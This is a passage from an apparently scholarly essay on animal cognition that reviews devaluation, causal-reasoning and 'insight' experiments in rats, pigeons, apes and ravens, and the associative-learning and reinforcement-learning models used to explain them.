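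In earlier experiments that Balleine and colleagues review, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar in a single session and then received one injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. In the next test, they pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again in between. If the illness had simply turned sugar into a sign of sickness, they should have pressed less even without tasting it again. Balleine and colleagues call this incentive learning, because the rat learns what the sugar is now worth to it by consuming it. Similarly, a person who was sick after eating oysters may order them again and discover only when the plate arrives that she can't face them.

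Robert Rescorla, whose model of conditioning uses prediction errors, found that rats worked less for a food after it had been paired with illness once, even though they had not tasted it again. The apparatus may explain why his result differed from those of earlier experiments. In those experiments, the rats had to press a lever and then push a panel to reach the sugar, and they pushed the panel less even without a second taste. Rescorla's rats had no panel to push, so their lever press or chain pull came immediately before the food.

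Balleine and colleagues tested this idea in the study with the lever and the chain. Half of their sixteen rats pulled the chain and then pressed the lever, and half did the reverse. In one thirty-minute session with sugar, the eight rats due for an immediate injection performed the first action 5.8 times a minute and the second 6.9 times. The eight due for an injection six hours later, too late to connect with the sugar, performed them 5.5 and 6.5 times a minute. In the unrewarded test the next day, the immediate group performed the second action less than the delayed group did, but the groups did not differ on the first. In a further experiment, the researchers injected all the rats immediately and then gave half of them a taste of sugar and the other half water. Tasting the sugar reduced the first action and had no further effect on the second.

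Balleine and colleagues conclude that Pavlovian conditioning affects the action nearest the reward, while the value a rat has learned by tasting controls the earlier action. So when a rat does the model-based sum after one bout of illness, it may still multiply 0.9 by the food's old value of 1, because it has not yet discovered that the value has changed.

The Pavlovian part also suggests another explanation of the original result. The sight of the lever might remind the rat of pellets it now dislikes, and so make it avoid the lever, even if it has no idea that *pressing* produces them. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* develops a model of this general kind, in which the lever calls up a representation of the food, and the animal's present state determines how strongly that representation favors an action. Training a rat to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for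 another doesn't rule out this explanation, because the lever would remind the rat of one food and the chain of the other. A better control would be a single pole that the rat pushes left for pellets and right for sugar. The pole would remind it of both foods, so the rat could stop pushing one way and keep pushing the other only if it had linked each movement to its own outcome.

### A learner that passes without looking ahead

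The calculation with the lever has only one step, from pressing to a pellet. A learner can get it right with a method that lies between the two described so far. In the successor representation, the learner stores, for each action, how often it expects to end up in each later situation. It also stores the present worth of each situation, and it finds the value of an action by multiplying the two and adding up the results. (The usual version gives less weight to situations further in the future, which makes no difference here.)

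Suppose a rat can choose between two doors. Door A opens on a corridor to a room with sugar, worth 1, and door B on a corridor to a room with plain grain, worth 0.5. After many trips, the rat has stored that door A always leads to the sugar and door B always leads to the grain, so door A is worth 1 and door B is worth 0.5. If illness reduces the worth of sugar to 0, door A is immediately worth 0, so the rat chooses door B and passes the devaluation test.

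In another test, the experimenter leaves the sugar as it was but switches the far ends of the corridors, then places the rat in each corridor so it learns that corridor A now leads to grain and corridor B to sugar. The rat then returns to the doors. A model-based learner works forward from door B to corridor B to sugar, and chooses B. A learner with a successor representation still has its old summary, in which door A leads to the sugar room, so it chooses A. Because it never stored the steps between the door and the room, it has to go through the doors again, probably several times, before its summary reflects the new route.

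A drop in lever pressing after devaluation therefore doesn't show that the rat thought through what pressing would do. Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008), in *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*, review evidence that comes closer to showing this. Rats that had explored a maze with no food in it went straight to the food on the first run after they discovered it, whereas rats new to the maze needed several trials. Either method could produce this result, since free exploration could also fill in the summary. Recordings from the hippocampus are stronger evidence. Some cells there are active when a rat is in a particular place. Before the rat chose a route, the cells for places along one path became active in order, followed by those for the other path. Looking up a stored summary wouldn't require this sequence. Shea and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

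### How practice turns an action into a habit

With enough practice, a rat may keep pressing a lever for a pellet it would refuse to eat. Psychologists call this a habit and attribute it to the kind of bond that Thorndike described. The law of effect may therefore explain some of what rats do, but not everything they learn.

The amount of practice only partly explains whether pressing becomes a habit. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that about 360 pairings of pressing and reward can produce a habit when rats can earn rewards throughout a long session. But when rats could earn pellets only during thirty-second tones, and only about half of the tones brought one, they were still sensitive to devaluation after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 pairings. Bouton and his colleagues then compared rats that earned a pellet in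 every tone with rats that earned one in half of them, keeping the total number of pairings the same. Only the first group formed a habit. Bouton proposes that an animal attends less to what it is doing once it can predict the reward. When a lever that slid into the box replaced the tone, though, both groups formed habits, and Bouton admits that he does not fully understand why.

Habits can also be undone. In Bouton's experiments, an unexpected reward or a move to a different box made the rats sensitive to the outcome again. They had evidently retained what they had learned about pressing and pellets.

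Theorists disagree about how habits and goals combine to produce a choice. In many models, an arbitrator gives control to one system or the other, for example to whichever is less uncertain about its values. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, propose a model without an arbitrator, in which preferences for the possible responses build up until one reaches a threshold. The habitual response starts ahead, and present goals determine how fast each preference grows. Suppose a driver knows that her usual turn leads to a blocked road. Ignoring the model's noise, her preference for the usual turn might start at 6 and gain 1 at each step, while her preference for the detour starts at 0 and gains 3. With a threshold of 12, the detour gets there in four steps and the usual turn in six. If she is in a hurry and settles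 for a threshold of 8, the usual turn gets there in two steps and the detour in three, so she takes the usual turn even though she knows the road is blocked.

### Looking for habits in people

Experimenters have had trouble producing the same change in people. In a study by Tricomi and colleagues, participants pressed keys for two snacks and then ate one until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day pressed the key for that snack less, but those who had trained for three days kept pressing it. Three later studies did not find this effect, including one conducted at several sites and one that repeated the original in a brain scanner.

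Two of those studies also found that most participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack even after a single day of training. Both papers interpreted this as evidence that the task produces habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many participants had still wanted the snack. Nobody had to eat it during the test, and someone who is full can reasonably collect chocolate for later. The researchers therefore used money, and devalued one of the two rewards by making it cost the participant money. They compared 55 students after one day of training with 52 after three. The extra training made no difference, and most students in both groups stopped working for the devalued reward. Those who kept working for it were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. In the data from the two earlier studies,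 people whose liking for the snack had fallen less also looked more habitual.

The suspicion about the snacks seems right, and the mistake is the same as concluding that the thirsty rats didn't want their reward. But the money experiment doesn't show that people lack habits, because its participants could take as long as they liked to respond. People do make habitual errors when experimenters force them to respond very quickly, and the same people respond to the current goal when they have longer to prepare. This is what one would expect if habitual responses are ready sooner than goal-directed ones.

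### Means and ends

Some philosophers require more than devaluation tests can show before they credit a creature with instrumental reasoning, which is reasoning about how to get what one wants. Suppose a woman wants to read in bed, finds that her lamp's bulb has burned out, and fetches the one from the hall. She doesn't want to have the hall bulb in her hand for its own sake, and she didn't have it there when she first thought of it. She represented having it as a possible state of affairs that would affect whether she could read, and she brought it about for that reason.

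She also has to represent the connection as a fact about the world. She knows that a working bulb would light the lamp whoever put it in, and she could have learned this by watching someone else. And she has to respond to new information. If she hears that the hall bulb has burned out too, she won't fetch it. If she were only following a sequence of habits, she would go to the hall even after hearing this, and even if she no longer wanted to read.

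None of this obviously requires language. A creature could represent causes in something like a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, and follow the arrows to see what an act would change. Or it could imagine the act and what would follow. It wouldn't need to state a general law about bulbs, and most people couldn't state one in any detail.

The rats that pulled a chain before pressing a lever provide some evidence of this. For a rat in the pull-first group, pulling never produced sugar by itself, but it allowed the next press to produce sugar. The rats were most likely to perform the second action within two seconds of the first, but performing the second did not affect when they next performed the first. A sequence of habits could explain that order, but not why the rats performed the first action less, as well as the second, once they had found out that the sugar was disgusting.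 A successor representation would explain this, however, and these rats had learned everything about the chain and the lever from their own pulls and presses. To find out whether a rat represents a connection that holds regardless of what it does, experimenters have to let it watch the events before it can act on them.

### Whether a link can be a belief

Heyes and Dickinson write of beliefs, but a much simpler mechanism might pass their tests. *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* (de Wit and Dickinson, 2009) discusses two theories that use only associations. In one, thinking of the outcome brings to mind the action that used to produce it, as the thought of sugar might make a rat think of pressing. In the other, the animal first thinks of a possible action, which brings the outcome to mind.

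The second theory fits the devaluation result well. The rat sees the lever and thinks of pressing it, which makes it think of the pellet. If the pellet now disgusts it, the rat doesn't press. This explanation requires only a link between ideas and some way for the rat's feelings about the pellet to encourage or discourage the act.

One objection is that a link of this kind doesn't represent anything as true. The word "salt" may make someone think of pepper without making her believe that salt causes pepper, or anything else about the two. A belief can be true or false, but it isn't clear that a tendency to think of one thing after another can be.

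But the rat's link between pressing the lever and getting pellets does more than the link between salt and pepper. It connects an act to its result, weakens when the act no longer affects that result, and leads the rat to press the lever when it wants pellets and leave it alone when it doesn't. If pressing no longer brings pellets and the rat still presses to get them, the rat is in a clear sense mistaken. "Associative" describes how the mechanism is built, and a mechanism built that way could still function as a belief, just as a calculator made of switches can add.

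Such a belief would be limited. Shea and colleagues distinguish representations made up of concepts from those that are not, and compare the second kind to the dish numbers in a Chinese restaurant. A chef who reads "142" on a waiter's slip prepares beef with rice, and can get the order right or wrong, but no part of the number stands for beef. The rat's link might likewise be correct or incorrect as a whole without containing a separate idea of causing that the rat could use elsewhere. A person who believes pressing the lever causes pellets to arrive can also wonder what else causes them to arrive, or deny that the lever does. The devaluation test gives no reason to think the rat can do either.

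The rats that stopped pressing the lever were still reasoning in more than the loosest sense. They had never pressed for a bad pellet, and they avoided the lever by combining two things they had learned separately. Hume's argument about custom allows for this. To meet the taking condition, a rat would also have to avoid the lever because it took the badness of the pellets to count against pressing. But a rat would avoid the lever just as promptly if the thought of pressing merely led to the thought of the pellet, and then to disgust.

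## Rats that sound the tone themselves: inference about causes

The rats in the devaluation experiments had learned about the chain and the lever by pulling and pressing them. In *Causal reasoning in rats* (Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues, 2006), rats at first only watched as a light came before a tone on some occasions and before food on others. Later they got a lever that sounded the tone. Blaisdell and his colleagues concluded that the rats made causal inferences that no associative theory of the time could explain.

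### Hearing a tone and making one

Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, compare the inference to one that people make at a front door. A chime usually means that someone is at the door, but a person who has just pressed her own doorbell has no reason to expect a visitor. The proposed criterion for causal reasoning is that a creature should treat an event differently when it has produced the event than when it has only observed it, if the difference matters to what comes next.

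Suppose a light comes on in one interval out of five. It always causes both a tone and food, and at first nothing else causes either. A rat that hears the tone without having noticed the light can be certain that the light came on, so the probability of food is 1. Now the rat gets a lever that sounds the tone, and presses it at a moment that has nothing to do with the light. The tone would have sounded whether or not the light came on, so it is not evidence that the light came on. The probability of food is still 0.2, as it was before the press.

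A learner that stored only how often food accompanied the tone would have a record of twenty out of twenty, so it would expect food whether the tone came on by itself or after a lever press. To get both cases right, it needs something like a diagram with one arrow from light to tone and another from light to food. A tone caused by a lever press is not a sign that the light came on, so it gives no reason to expect food.

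The diagram doesn't always change the prediction. If instead the tone brings the light and the light brings the food, the probability of food is 1 whether the rat makes the tone or hears it. A rat that reasons about causes should therefore expect food less after making the tone itself when tone and food share a cause, but not when the tone leads to the food, so a rat that checked for food less after every sound it made would fail the test.

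### The light, the tone and the new lever

*Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* (Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann, 2006) describes one experiment with forty rats. The common-cause groups saw a flashing light for ten seconds and then heard a tone for ten seconds, six times a day for four days. For the chain groups, the tone came before the light. Over the next two days, all the rats got sugar solution after the light, 24 times in total.

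The experimenters then put a lever in each box. For half the rats in each kind of training, pressing the lever sounded the tone. Each of these rats had a partner whose lever did nothing, but which heard a tone whenever the first rat produced one. Both rats in a pair therefore heard the same number of tones and, because the experimenters gave no food during the test, had the same number of chances to learn that none was coming. The experimenters measured how often each rat poked its nose into the feeder.

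After both kinds of training, rats that had made the tone poked less while it sounded than rats that had only heard it. The predicted pattern appeared between ten and twenty seconds after the tone ended, when only the common-cause rats poked differently depending on whether they had made the tone or heard it. That is the right time to look for expectations of food in the chain groups, because in their training the tone was followed by ten seconds of light and then sugar. It seems late for the common-cause groups, for whom the tone and the sugar had each come straight after the light.

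Another experiment gave clearer results during the sound itself. Its rats had the common-cause training and also heard a second sound that always came together with sugar. They poked less during a tone they had made than during one they had only heard, but making the second sound had no such effect. The analysis included 23 of the 32 rats, and the test for the difference between the two sounds gave a p-value of exactly 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

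Unlike in the worked example, no rat ever got the tone and the sugar after the same flash of light, so a rat that kept accurate records would have learned that the tone means no food. Blaisdell proposes that rats with little training join the separate links into one model, and learn only after many more trials that the tone and sugar really don't occur together.

The light raises a similar problem. If a rat can see that the light is off, the tone should make no difference to whether it expects food, whoever produced the tone. Bowers and Timberlake point out that the prediction holds only if the rat doesn't know whether the light came on. In the forty-rat experiment, the team had removed the bulb before the test, which may have left the rats unsure. Bowers and Timberlake suggest that the rats might instead treat the light, the tone and the food as effects of an unseen cause. The prediction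 would then hold, and we wouldn't have to assume that rats take whatever comes first to be a cause.

There is some evidence that rats treat a hidden bulb differently from an unlit one. *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?* (Dwyer and Burgess, 2011) discusses experiments in which Fast and Blaisdell taught rats that pressing a lever would bring food when either of two lights was on alone, but not when both were on. With one light on, the rats pressed less if the other bulb was covered than if they could see that it was off. It looks as if they were allowing for the chance that the hidden bulb was lit. But rats could also learn about the sight of an unlit bulb as they learn about any other sight, and covering the bulb would then remove part of what they had learned to respond to.

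### Busy at the lever

Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, proposed a much simpler explanation of the main result. While a rat is occupied at the lever it has just pressed, it can't have its nose in the feeder, so it will check for food less during a tone it has made, whether or not it expects food.

The original team had considered this. In the experiment with the second sound, rats that had pressed for that sound went on to poke at a high rate, so pressing did not prevent poking. The team also found that rats that made the tone pressed about as often (21 times on average) as rats that heard it (19). Those totals don't settle the matter, because they don't separate presses made during the tone from presses at other times. In the forty-rat experiment, a programming error destroyed the lever data.

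When Dwyer and his colleagues repeated the procedure and recorded both pressing and feeder checking during the tone, the groups that pressed more checked the feeder less. A more damaging result for the causal account was that making a sound also reduced checking after the control training, where a causal model predicts no reduction. Dwyer and Burgess cite a contrary result from a 2008 study by Leising and other members of the original team.

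Competition between responses could still conceal causal reasoning. Dwyer and Burgess give the example of someone who turns on a sprinkler at the front of the house, which wets the windows. She can't take in the washing at the back at the same moment, but she may also know that wet windows no longer mean rain. Burgess, Dwyer and Honey (2012), in *Re-assessing causal accounts of learnt behavior in rats*, reused the common-cause and chain procedures, and in some experiments they reduced the competition, for example by withdrawing the lever as soon as the rat pressed it. If competition had been hiding an inference, reducing it should have revealed the inference. In one of these experiments, common-cause rats approached the feeder *more* after making the sound than after hearing it.

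### What the rats did second by second

The earlier experimenters had counted behavior in ten-second blocks, starting when the tone began. Bowers and Timberlake thought this measured too little. They trained twenty rats, ten of which could sound the tone, and recorded continuously whether each rat was touching the lever, had its nose in the feeder or was standing at the far side of the box. They then divided the record into two-second periods.

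Their own explanation starts from how rats feed. A hungry rat that grabs or bites a small object sticking out of the wall, such as a lever, is treating it much like a cricket. When hunting, a rat first noses around likely places, then seizes its prey. On this view, a rat that presses the lever has just moved on from searching and is near the peak of its motivation to feed. Its partner hears the tone at an arbitrary moment and is more likely to respond by searching the feeder.

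The main result appeared again. During the ten seconds of tone, rats that had sounded it themselves spent about 1.3 seconds less in the feeder than their partners. But in the ten seconds before the tone, they had spent about 1.2 seconds more there. Nobody had looked at this earlier period in the original experiment, and of the three accounts, only the feeding account predicted the difference found there.

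A defender of causal models could reasonably reply that a rat's beliefs about the tone don't affect what it does before the tone sounds. Two other findings are harder to explain. First, after making the tone, the rats checked the feeder less often than they usually did during the session. A rat that discounts its own tone should check about as often as usual, because in the worked example making the tone leaves the chance of food at 0.2, where it was before the press. Second, the partners, whose levers did nothing, also visited the feeder more just before a press and less just after it, even though their presses produced no tone to discount.

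The measurements also count against simple competition. If being at the lever just kept rats from the feeder, the effect should have worn off in a second or two, since the feeder was only about five centimeters away. To fit the data by delay alone, Bowers and Timberlake had to assume that touching the lever kept a rat from the feeder for about fourteen seconds. Rats that had just pressed were also at the far side of the box during the tone at least as much as their partners, even though it was farther from the lever than the feeder was.

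They also found almost no relation between touching the lever and nosing the feeder over ten-second stretches. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Dwyer and Burgess had pointed out, a generally active rat may do more of both, which would hide any competition between them.

The feeding account fits the curve of feeder visits best. It has five adjustable numbers, while its rivals have one to three, but it still came out ahead on a measure that penalizes extra numbers. The data come from only ten rats, which sounded the tone between two and nine times each. The experiment also had no control training, so it can't explain why the original rats checked the feeder less after making the tone but not after making the sound that came with sugar. If pressing is just part of a feeding sequence, both sounds should have given the same result. Bowers and Timberlake answer that presenting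 sugar and sound together produces much stronger conditioning, and that Dwyer's group had found the drop in the control conditions too. The choice between the accounts therefore depends on whether the drop occurs only with sounds that share a cause with the food, and the laboratories disagree about that.

Bowers and Timberlake don't conclude that the causal arithmetic is useless. It describes what a rational agent should expect, and the rats' behavior at the feeder still went in the predicted direction. A well-organized sequence of motives might produce sensible behavior without the rat having any diagram of causes. In a companion study, *Intervening to learn about effects of one's actions* (2018), they found that producing a stimulus rather than receiving it changed how much rats moved around, but not the standard measures of seeking food. This result is hard to interpret on most theories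 of causal reasoning, and it isn't what we would expect if the rats had simply ruled out the light as the cause.

### A stricter standard for rats

In *Can Rats Reason?*, Savanah reviews experiments of this kind, along with others on navigation, memory and choice, and finds that none of them establishes rationality. Savanah defines rationality as conscious inference using concepts, so an experiment has to rule out inborn behavior, associative learning and anything else that runs like a program. The rats that stopped working for sugar after it had made them ill don't meet this standard either. Savanah thinks they could have perceived the lever as offering something harmful, much as an animal perceives that a branch will bear its weight, without having any concept of sugar or harm.

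Part of the case concerns an experiment on blocking by Beckers and colleagues. In blocking, a rat first learns that a sound, A, is followed by a shock. It then receives A and a new signal, X, together, followed by the same shock, and comes to fear X less than it would if it had not already learned about A. Learning by prediction error explains this without any inference. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, the values of all the signals present add up to a single prediction. If A already has a value of 1 and the shock counts as 1, the error on the joint trial is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so X gains no value.

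Beckers and colleagues looked for signs of reasoning in the exceptions. If fish gives someone a rash, and fish with nuts gives her the same rash, she can rule out the nuts only if a second cause would have made the rash worse. The experimenters first showed some rats that two shock signals together brought a shock no stronger than either did alone. These rats later feared X, as they should if they had no grounds for ruling it out. But Haselgrove later reproduced the results with the Rescorla–Wagner model by assuming that the signals shared some feature, so that what a rat learned about the early ones carried over to the later ones. The assumption is not far-fetched, since five of the six signals were sounds.

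Kutlu and Schmajuk similarly reproduced Blaisdell's results with a model built from associations and attention. Savanah takes such simulations to suggest that the rats' behavior may be "programmatic". This conclusion is premature, since equations could also reproduce a person's behavior when she reasons about a doorbell. A simulation is evidence against causal reasoning when nothing in the model distinguishes causes from events that merely accompany an effect, because the behavior then doesn't require that distinction. A model can also match the original counts and still be wrong about why the rats behaved as they did. Kutlu and Schmajuk's model attributes the drop to a reduced expectation of food, so the finer measurements of 2018 count against it as well.

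Savanah also asks why the rats kept checking for food if they had worked out that none was coming. Blaisdell's answer was that a rat might check to be sure. That seems right, at least for a while, because a one-in-five chance of sugar is worth a short walk. People also check their pockets for keys they are fairly sure they left at home. Savanah accepts that checking is compatible with being rational, and objects only to treating a modest reduction in checking as proof that the rats reasoned.

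To get a cleaner result, Savanah proposes teaching rats to push two blocks, one twice as tall as the other, and to climb onto the shorter one. The experimenter would then put food on a high platform and see whether a rat pushes the blocks together to make a staircase. Savanah would accept a single success as sufficient evidence. That standard is lenient, given how often simple mechanisms have turned out to produce clever-looking behavior, but it would at least be easy to tell whether a rat had built the staircase.

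### Programs trained on many small causal problems

The rats had no training in causal problems before the experiment, and nobody rewarded them for distinguishing causes from things that merely occur together. Engineers can reward a program for making this distinction. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta and colleagues (2019) used rewards to train neural networks on a long series of small problems. Each problem had five variables, with a new pattern of causes among them. The network first had a few steps to gather information, either by watching the variables or by setting some of them itself. The experimenters then forced one variable to a low value, and the network had to pick the variable that would now be highest. Its reward was the value of the variable it picked.

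The quiz depends on the difference between observing and intervening. Suppose A raises B. When the program only observes, a low B goes with a low A. But if the experimenters force B down, A stays where it was. A program that relied on past correlations would avoid A and lose reward.

After training, the researchers fixed the connection strengths and gave the program new causal patterns. It could then work out how the new variables affected one another only through the changing activity of its units during the problem. The trained programs could draw causal conclusions from observation alone, and those allowed to intervene chose informative interventions. Some could also answer a counterfactual question about what would have happened on a particular occasion if one variable had been different.

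In the earlier example with two food boxes, a learner used reward to choose between two rules that the modeler had supplied. Nobody gave Dasgupta's programs a rule for causal inference. Reward shaped a procedure that used evidence about one set of variables to predict what an intervention would do, and the procedure worked on new sets. This is a good reason to reject the claim that learning from reward can produce only stored responses to familiar situations. But the problems all had the same form, with a handful of variables already picked out and the same kind of quiz each time, whereas a rat in a box has to work out for itself that the light, the tone and the lever are the things worth relating.

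Later work suggests that a program can learn how to experiment without running its own experiments during training. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained programs to imitate records of an expert who first experimented and then used the results to pursue a goal. When the programs could act for themselves, they experimented too, and they found and used causal links that had not appeared in the records. They still had to intervene to discover these links.

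## Pigeons that move a box to reach a banana

In 1917, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described six chimpanzees in a room where a banana hung out of reach in one corner. A small wooden crate stood about two and a half meters from the spot beneath the banana. All six chimpanzees jumped for the banana and missed. Then one of them paced about for several minutes, suddenly moved the crate to within half a meter of that spot, jumped and tore the banana down.

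Köhler took such solutions as signs of insight because the chimpanzee paused, then suddenly solved the problem and carried out the solution smoothly, without the fumbling of Thorndike's cats. But little is known about what Köhler's chimpanzees had done with boxes before. An animal that had often pushed crates around and climbed on them might solve the problem by combining old habits. Testing this requires an animal whose whole history with boxes is on record.

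### Training each part separately

Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, chose pigeons because they do not normally push objects toward targets or climb on one object to reach another. They gave the birds food for pushing a small cardboard box toward a green spot placed at random along the wall. They also trained the birds not to push when there was no spot, by withholding food until they stopped. Separately, they fixed the box to the floor under a toy banana and rewarded the birds for climbing onto the box and pecking the banana. They also left each bird alone with the banana out of reach until the bird stopped jumping or flying at it. One bird took a week to learn to push toward the spot, another took four weeks and another took eight. The banana was never present during the pushing training, and no bird ever earned food for moving the box toward it.

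For the test, the experimenters hung the banana 41 centimeters above the floor, put the box somewhere else and removed the green spot. The first three birds with the full training behaved very similarly. Each stretched and turned beneath the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then, rather suddenly, the bird began to push the box toward the banana, looking at the banana and correcting its course as it went. It stopped in the right place, climbed onto the box and pecked the banana, within about two minutes. A fourth bird took 24 minutes, but it spent the first 20 under bright film lights and succeeded just under four minutes after the experimenters dimmed them.

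Seven other birds had been trained differently. Two had learned to peck the banana but not to climb, and they only stretched toward the banana and soon gave up, although the box stood directly beneath it. Two that had learned to climb but not to push left the box where it was. Another two had learned to climb and had also spent long periods pushing the box around with no target. In the test they pushed it all over the floor, and after more than 14 minutes one of them happened to stop in the right place and climbed up. The last bird had learned both to climb and to push the box to a target, but the experimenters had not discouraged it from jumping. It jumped and flew at the banana for several minutes, much as Köhler's chimpanzees had, then pushed the box into place and solved the problem after about seven minutes.

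The pigeons solved the problem the first time they met it, not by slow trial and error. Epstein's letter *Pigeons, canaries and problem-solving* (1984) contrasts them with a canary that another researcher had put forward as an earlier case of insight. The canary had needed 25 rewarded trials before it could move its box smoothly into place. The pigeons met all of Köhler's criteria, so either pigeons have insight or the criteria don't show what he thought they showed.

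### How the parts might combine

Epstein and colleagues tentatively explained each step of the solution. At first the banana and the box prompt different behaviors, and the competition between them makes the bird look confused. The bird soon reaches for the banana less, because it has recently learned that reaching doesn't work. It therefore turns to the box more often, and facing the box is similar to the situation in which pushing used to earn food. Once the box is under the banana, the bird sees the arrangement that has always led it to climb and peck. They called this last step automatic chaining, because one act produces the situation that prompts the next.

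On this account, the bird doesn't have to think of the box under the banana before seeing it there. The rats that stopped pressing a lever for pellets that had made them ill did more than this, because nothing in front of them was unpleasant.

Epstein and his colleagues admitted that their account did not explain why the birds pushed the box toward the banana, when they had only ever pushed it toward a green spot. Birds that had learned to push the box toward the spot but had never pecked the banana did not push the box toward the banana until the experimenters trained them to peck it. A history of reward seems to have made the banana a target, as the spot had been, although the two look nothing alike. One could describe this as the bird generalizing from one source of food to another, or as the bird seeing where the box needs to go. The 1984 experiment doesn't settle which description is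 right.

### A box that no pigeon can stand on

Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, first repeated the experiment with two birds. One failed its first test, pushing the box around the whole arena for twenty minutes and often passing near the banana. Cook and Fowler had not taught it to stop pushing when there was no target. They added this training, along with a two-second wait between reaching the target and getting food. The bird then solved the problem in 128 seconds, and every push brought the box closer to the banana. The other bird, which had the improved training from the start, took 166 seconds. Both also succeeded with a red box they had stood on but never pushed, though they took roughly eight and ten minutes.

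Then Cook and Fowler gave pigeons a choice of two blue boxes. One had a flat top, and the other had a funnel sticking up from the middle and blunt metal prongs around the edge, so a bird could not comfortably stand on it. The pigeons had earned food equally for pushing either box to a target, and had practiced standing only on other boxes. If they pushed a box in order to stand on it, they should ignore the one with the funnel, but if they pushed because pushing had earned them food, they should move both.

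One of the birds that had solved the original problem moved both boxes around the arena in two tests of about ten minutes each and never reached the banana. In the first test, it pushed the useless funnel box 138 centimeters and the useful flat box 108. A new bird reached the banana in all three of its two-box tests, after 214, 262 and 57 seconds. In the first, it concentrated on the flat box, as a bird that understood the problem would. But in the second it moved the funnel box 302 centimeters and the flat one 183, and in the third it alternated between the boxes. With only the flat box in the arena, it had needed 24 seconds. It could also tell the boxes apart, since it quickly learned to push only the funnel box when only that box earned food.

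Cook and Fowler conclude that the pigeons probably did not understand what the box was for, and that their earlier success came from chaining. This is the best explanation of the two-box tests, though it rests on two birds, since a third barely touched either box. The birds had earned food with both boxes, and having both present may have distracted them too much to use what they knew. The pigeons also had very little experience of standing on things, whereas a person who can see at a glance that she can't stand on a funnel has been climbing on furniture since she was one.

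Cook and Fowler accept that their birds could have learned to choose the right box if they had practiced standing on it, but this would have spoiled the test by giving them a history of reward for using that box. They also suggest a way to find out why pigeons push toward the banana. If a bird does so only because it has received a lot of food in that part of the arena, it should have trouble choosing between the banana and another place where it has received as much.

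### How reward travels backward

Chaining works over longer periods if the situations that lead to a reward become rewarding themselves. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. A dog that has often heard a click just before getting food will learn new tricks for the click alone.

Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, put this into a simple mathematical model. The learner stores a value v for each action in each situation, and a value w for each situation itself. Suppose that an action leads to a new situation with an inborn worth of u (food has a high u, a click has none) and a learned worth of w′. The learner then updates both the action it took and the situation it has just left:

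v becomes v + a(u + w′ − v)

w becomes w + a(u + w′ − w)

These are the same as the rule for learning by prediction error, except that the reward now includes the learned value of the new situation.

Suppose an ape can pick up a tube, carry it to an apparatus and use it to get food worth 1. All the learned values start at 0, and a is 0.5. On the first trial, picking up the tube leads only to the apparatus, which is still worth nothing, so the value of picking it up stays at 0. Using the tube then brings food, and the worth of being at the apparatus with the tube rises to 0.5. On the second trial, picking up the tube leads to a situation worth 0.5, so its value rises to 0.25, while the worth of being at the apparatus with the tube rises to 0.75. After the third trial the two values are 0.5 and 0.875. If the ape can now choose between the tube and a snack worth a third as much as the food,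 the tube has the higher value. Without w′ in the rule, picking up the tube would never gain value, because it never brings food directly, and the ape would come to prefer the snack.

Enquist and his colleagues point out that conditioned reinforcement is closely related to methods engineers use to train programs by reward. They think conditioned reinforcement and inborn tendencies may together be enough to explain how most or even all nonhuman animals learn to behave efficiently.

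### Apes and ravens that choose a tool for later

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, applied this model to two well-known studies of planning. In one, by Mulcahy and Call, orangutans and bonobos learned to get a reward with a tube or a hook. The experimenters then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose between the right tool and three useless objects. They led the ape out of the room and let it back in after an hour, or after 14 hours in one experiment. An ape that had taken the right tool could then use it. In the other study, by Kabadayi and Osvath, ravens learned to drop a stone into an apparatus and to trade a bottle cap with a person for food. They later had to pick the stone or the cap over useless objects, and wait 15 minutes or 17 hours to use it. In some tests the ravens could take a small piece of food at once instead. Apes and ravens both chose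 the right object more often than chance, and both teams concluded that their animals had planned.

Lind put 500 simulated animals through each study. Each animal chose an option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of that option's stored value. If the tool and three useless objects all have a value of 1, the animal picks the tool a quarter of the time. If training has raised the tool's value to 4, it picks the tool about 87 percent of the time. The waiting made little difference because the model treats learned values as long-term memories, and real ravens also remember the next day how to trade a bottle cap.

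The simulated animals chose the right objects well above chance. The simulated ravens also passed up the small piece of food and, like the real ravens, did better than the apes. Lind attributes this difference to training, because the ravens practiced trading the cap at least 35 times and had a chance to learn that the other objects were useless, while the apes had fewer practice trials and no such chance. Without conditioned reinforcement, the model reproduced neither study's results.

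The real ravens did better with the stone than the simulated ones. The model fit worst in an experiment that Mulcahy and Call had designed to rule out conditioning, in which two new apes got a reward for bringing the tool back but didn't have to use it. They brought it back only 2 times in 16, less often than the model predicted. Lind notes that a larger penalty for useless actions would narrow the gap, but a better fit is poor evidence for a model that was adjusted after seeing the result. He argues more convincingly that the connection between the tool and the reward was unclear in that experiment, so it is hard to know what a planner would have done.

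Lind concludes only that we can't rule out associative learning as a complete explanation of these studies. That seems right, as much because of a weakness in the studies as because of the model's strength. Each animal had already earned food with the right object, and kept earning food for correct choices during the tests. Lind recommends testing without rewards, as experimenters do after devaluing an outcome. One could go further and make the food disgusting to the apes, in another room, before they choose. An ape that plans should then lose interest in the tube, while one that relies on conditioned reinforcement should still take it, because the tube's stored value would not have changed.

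### Whether animals can run through events in their minds

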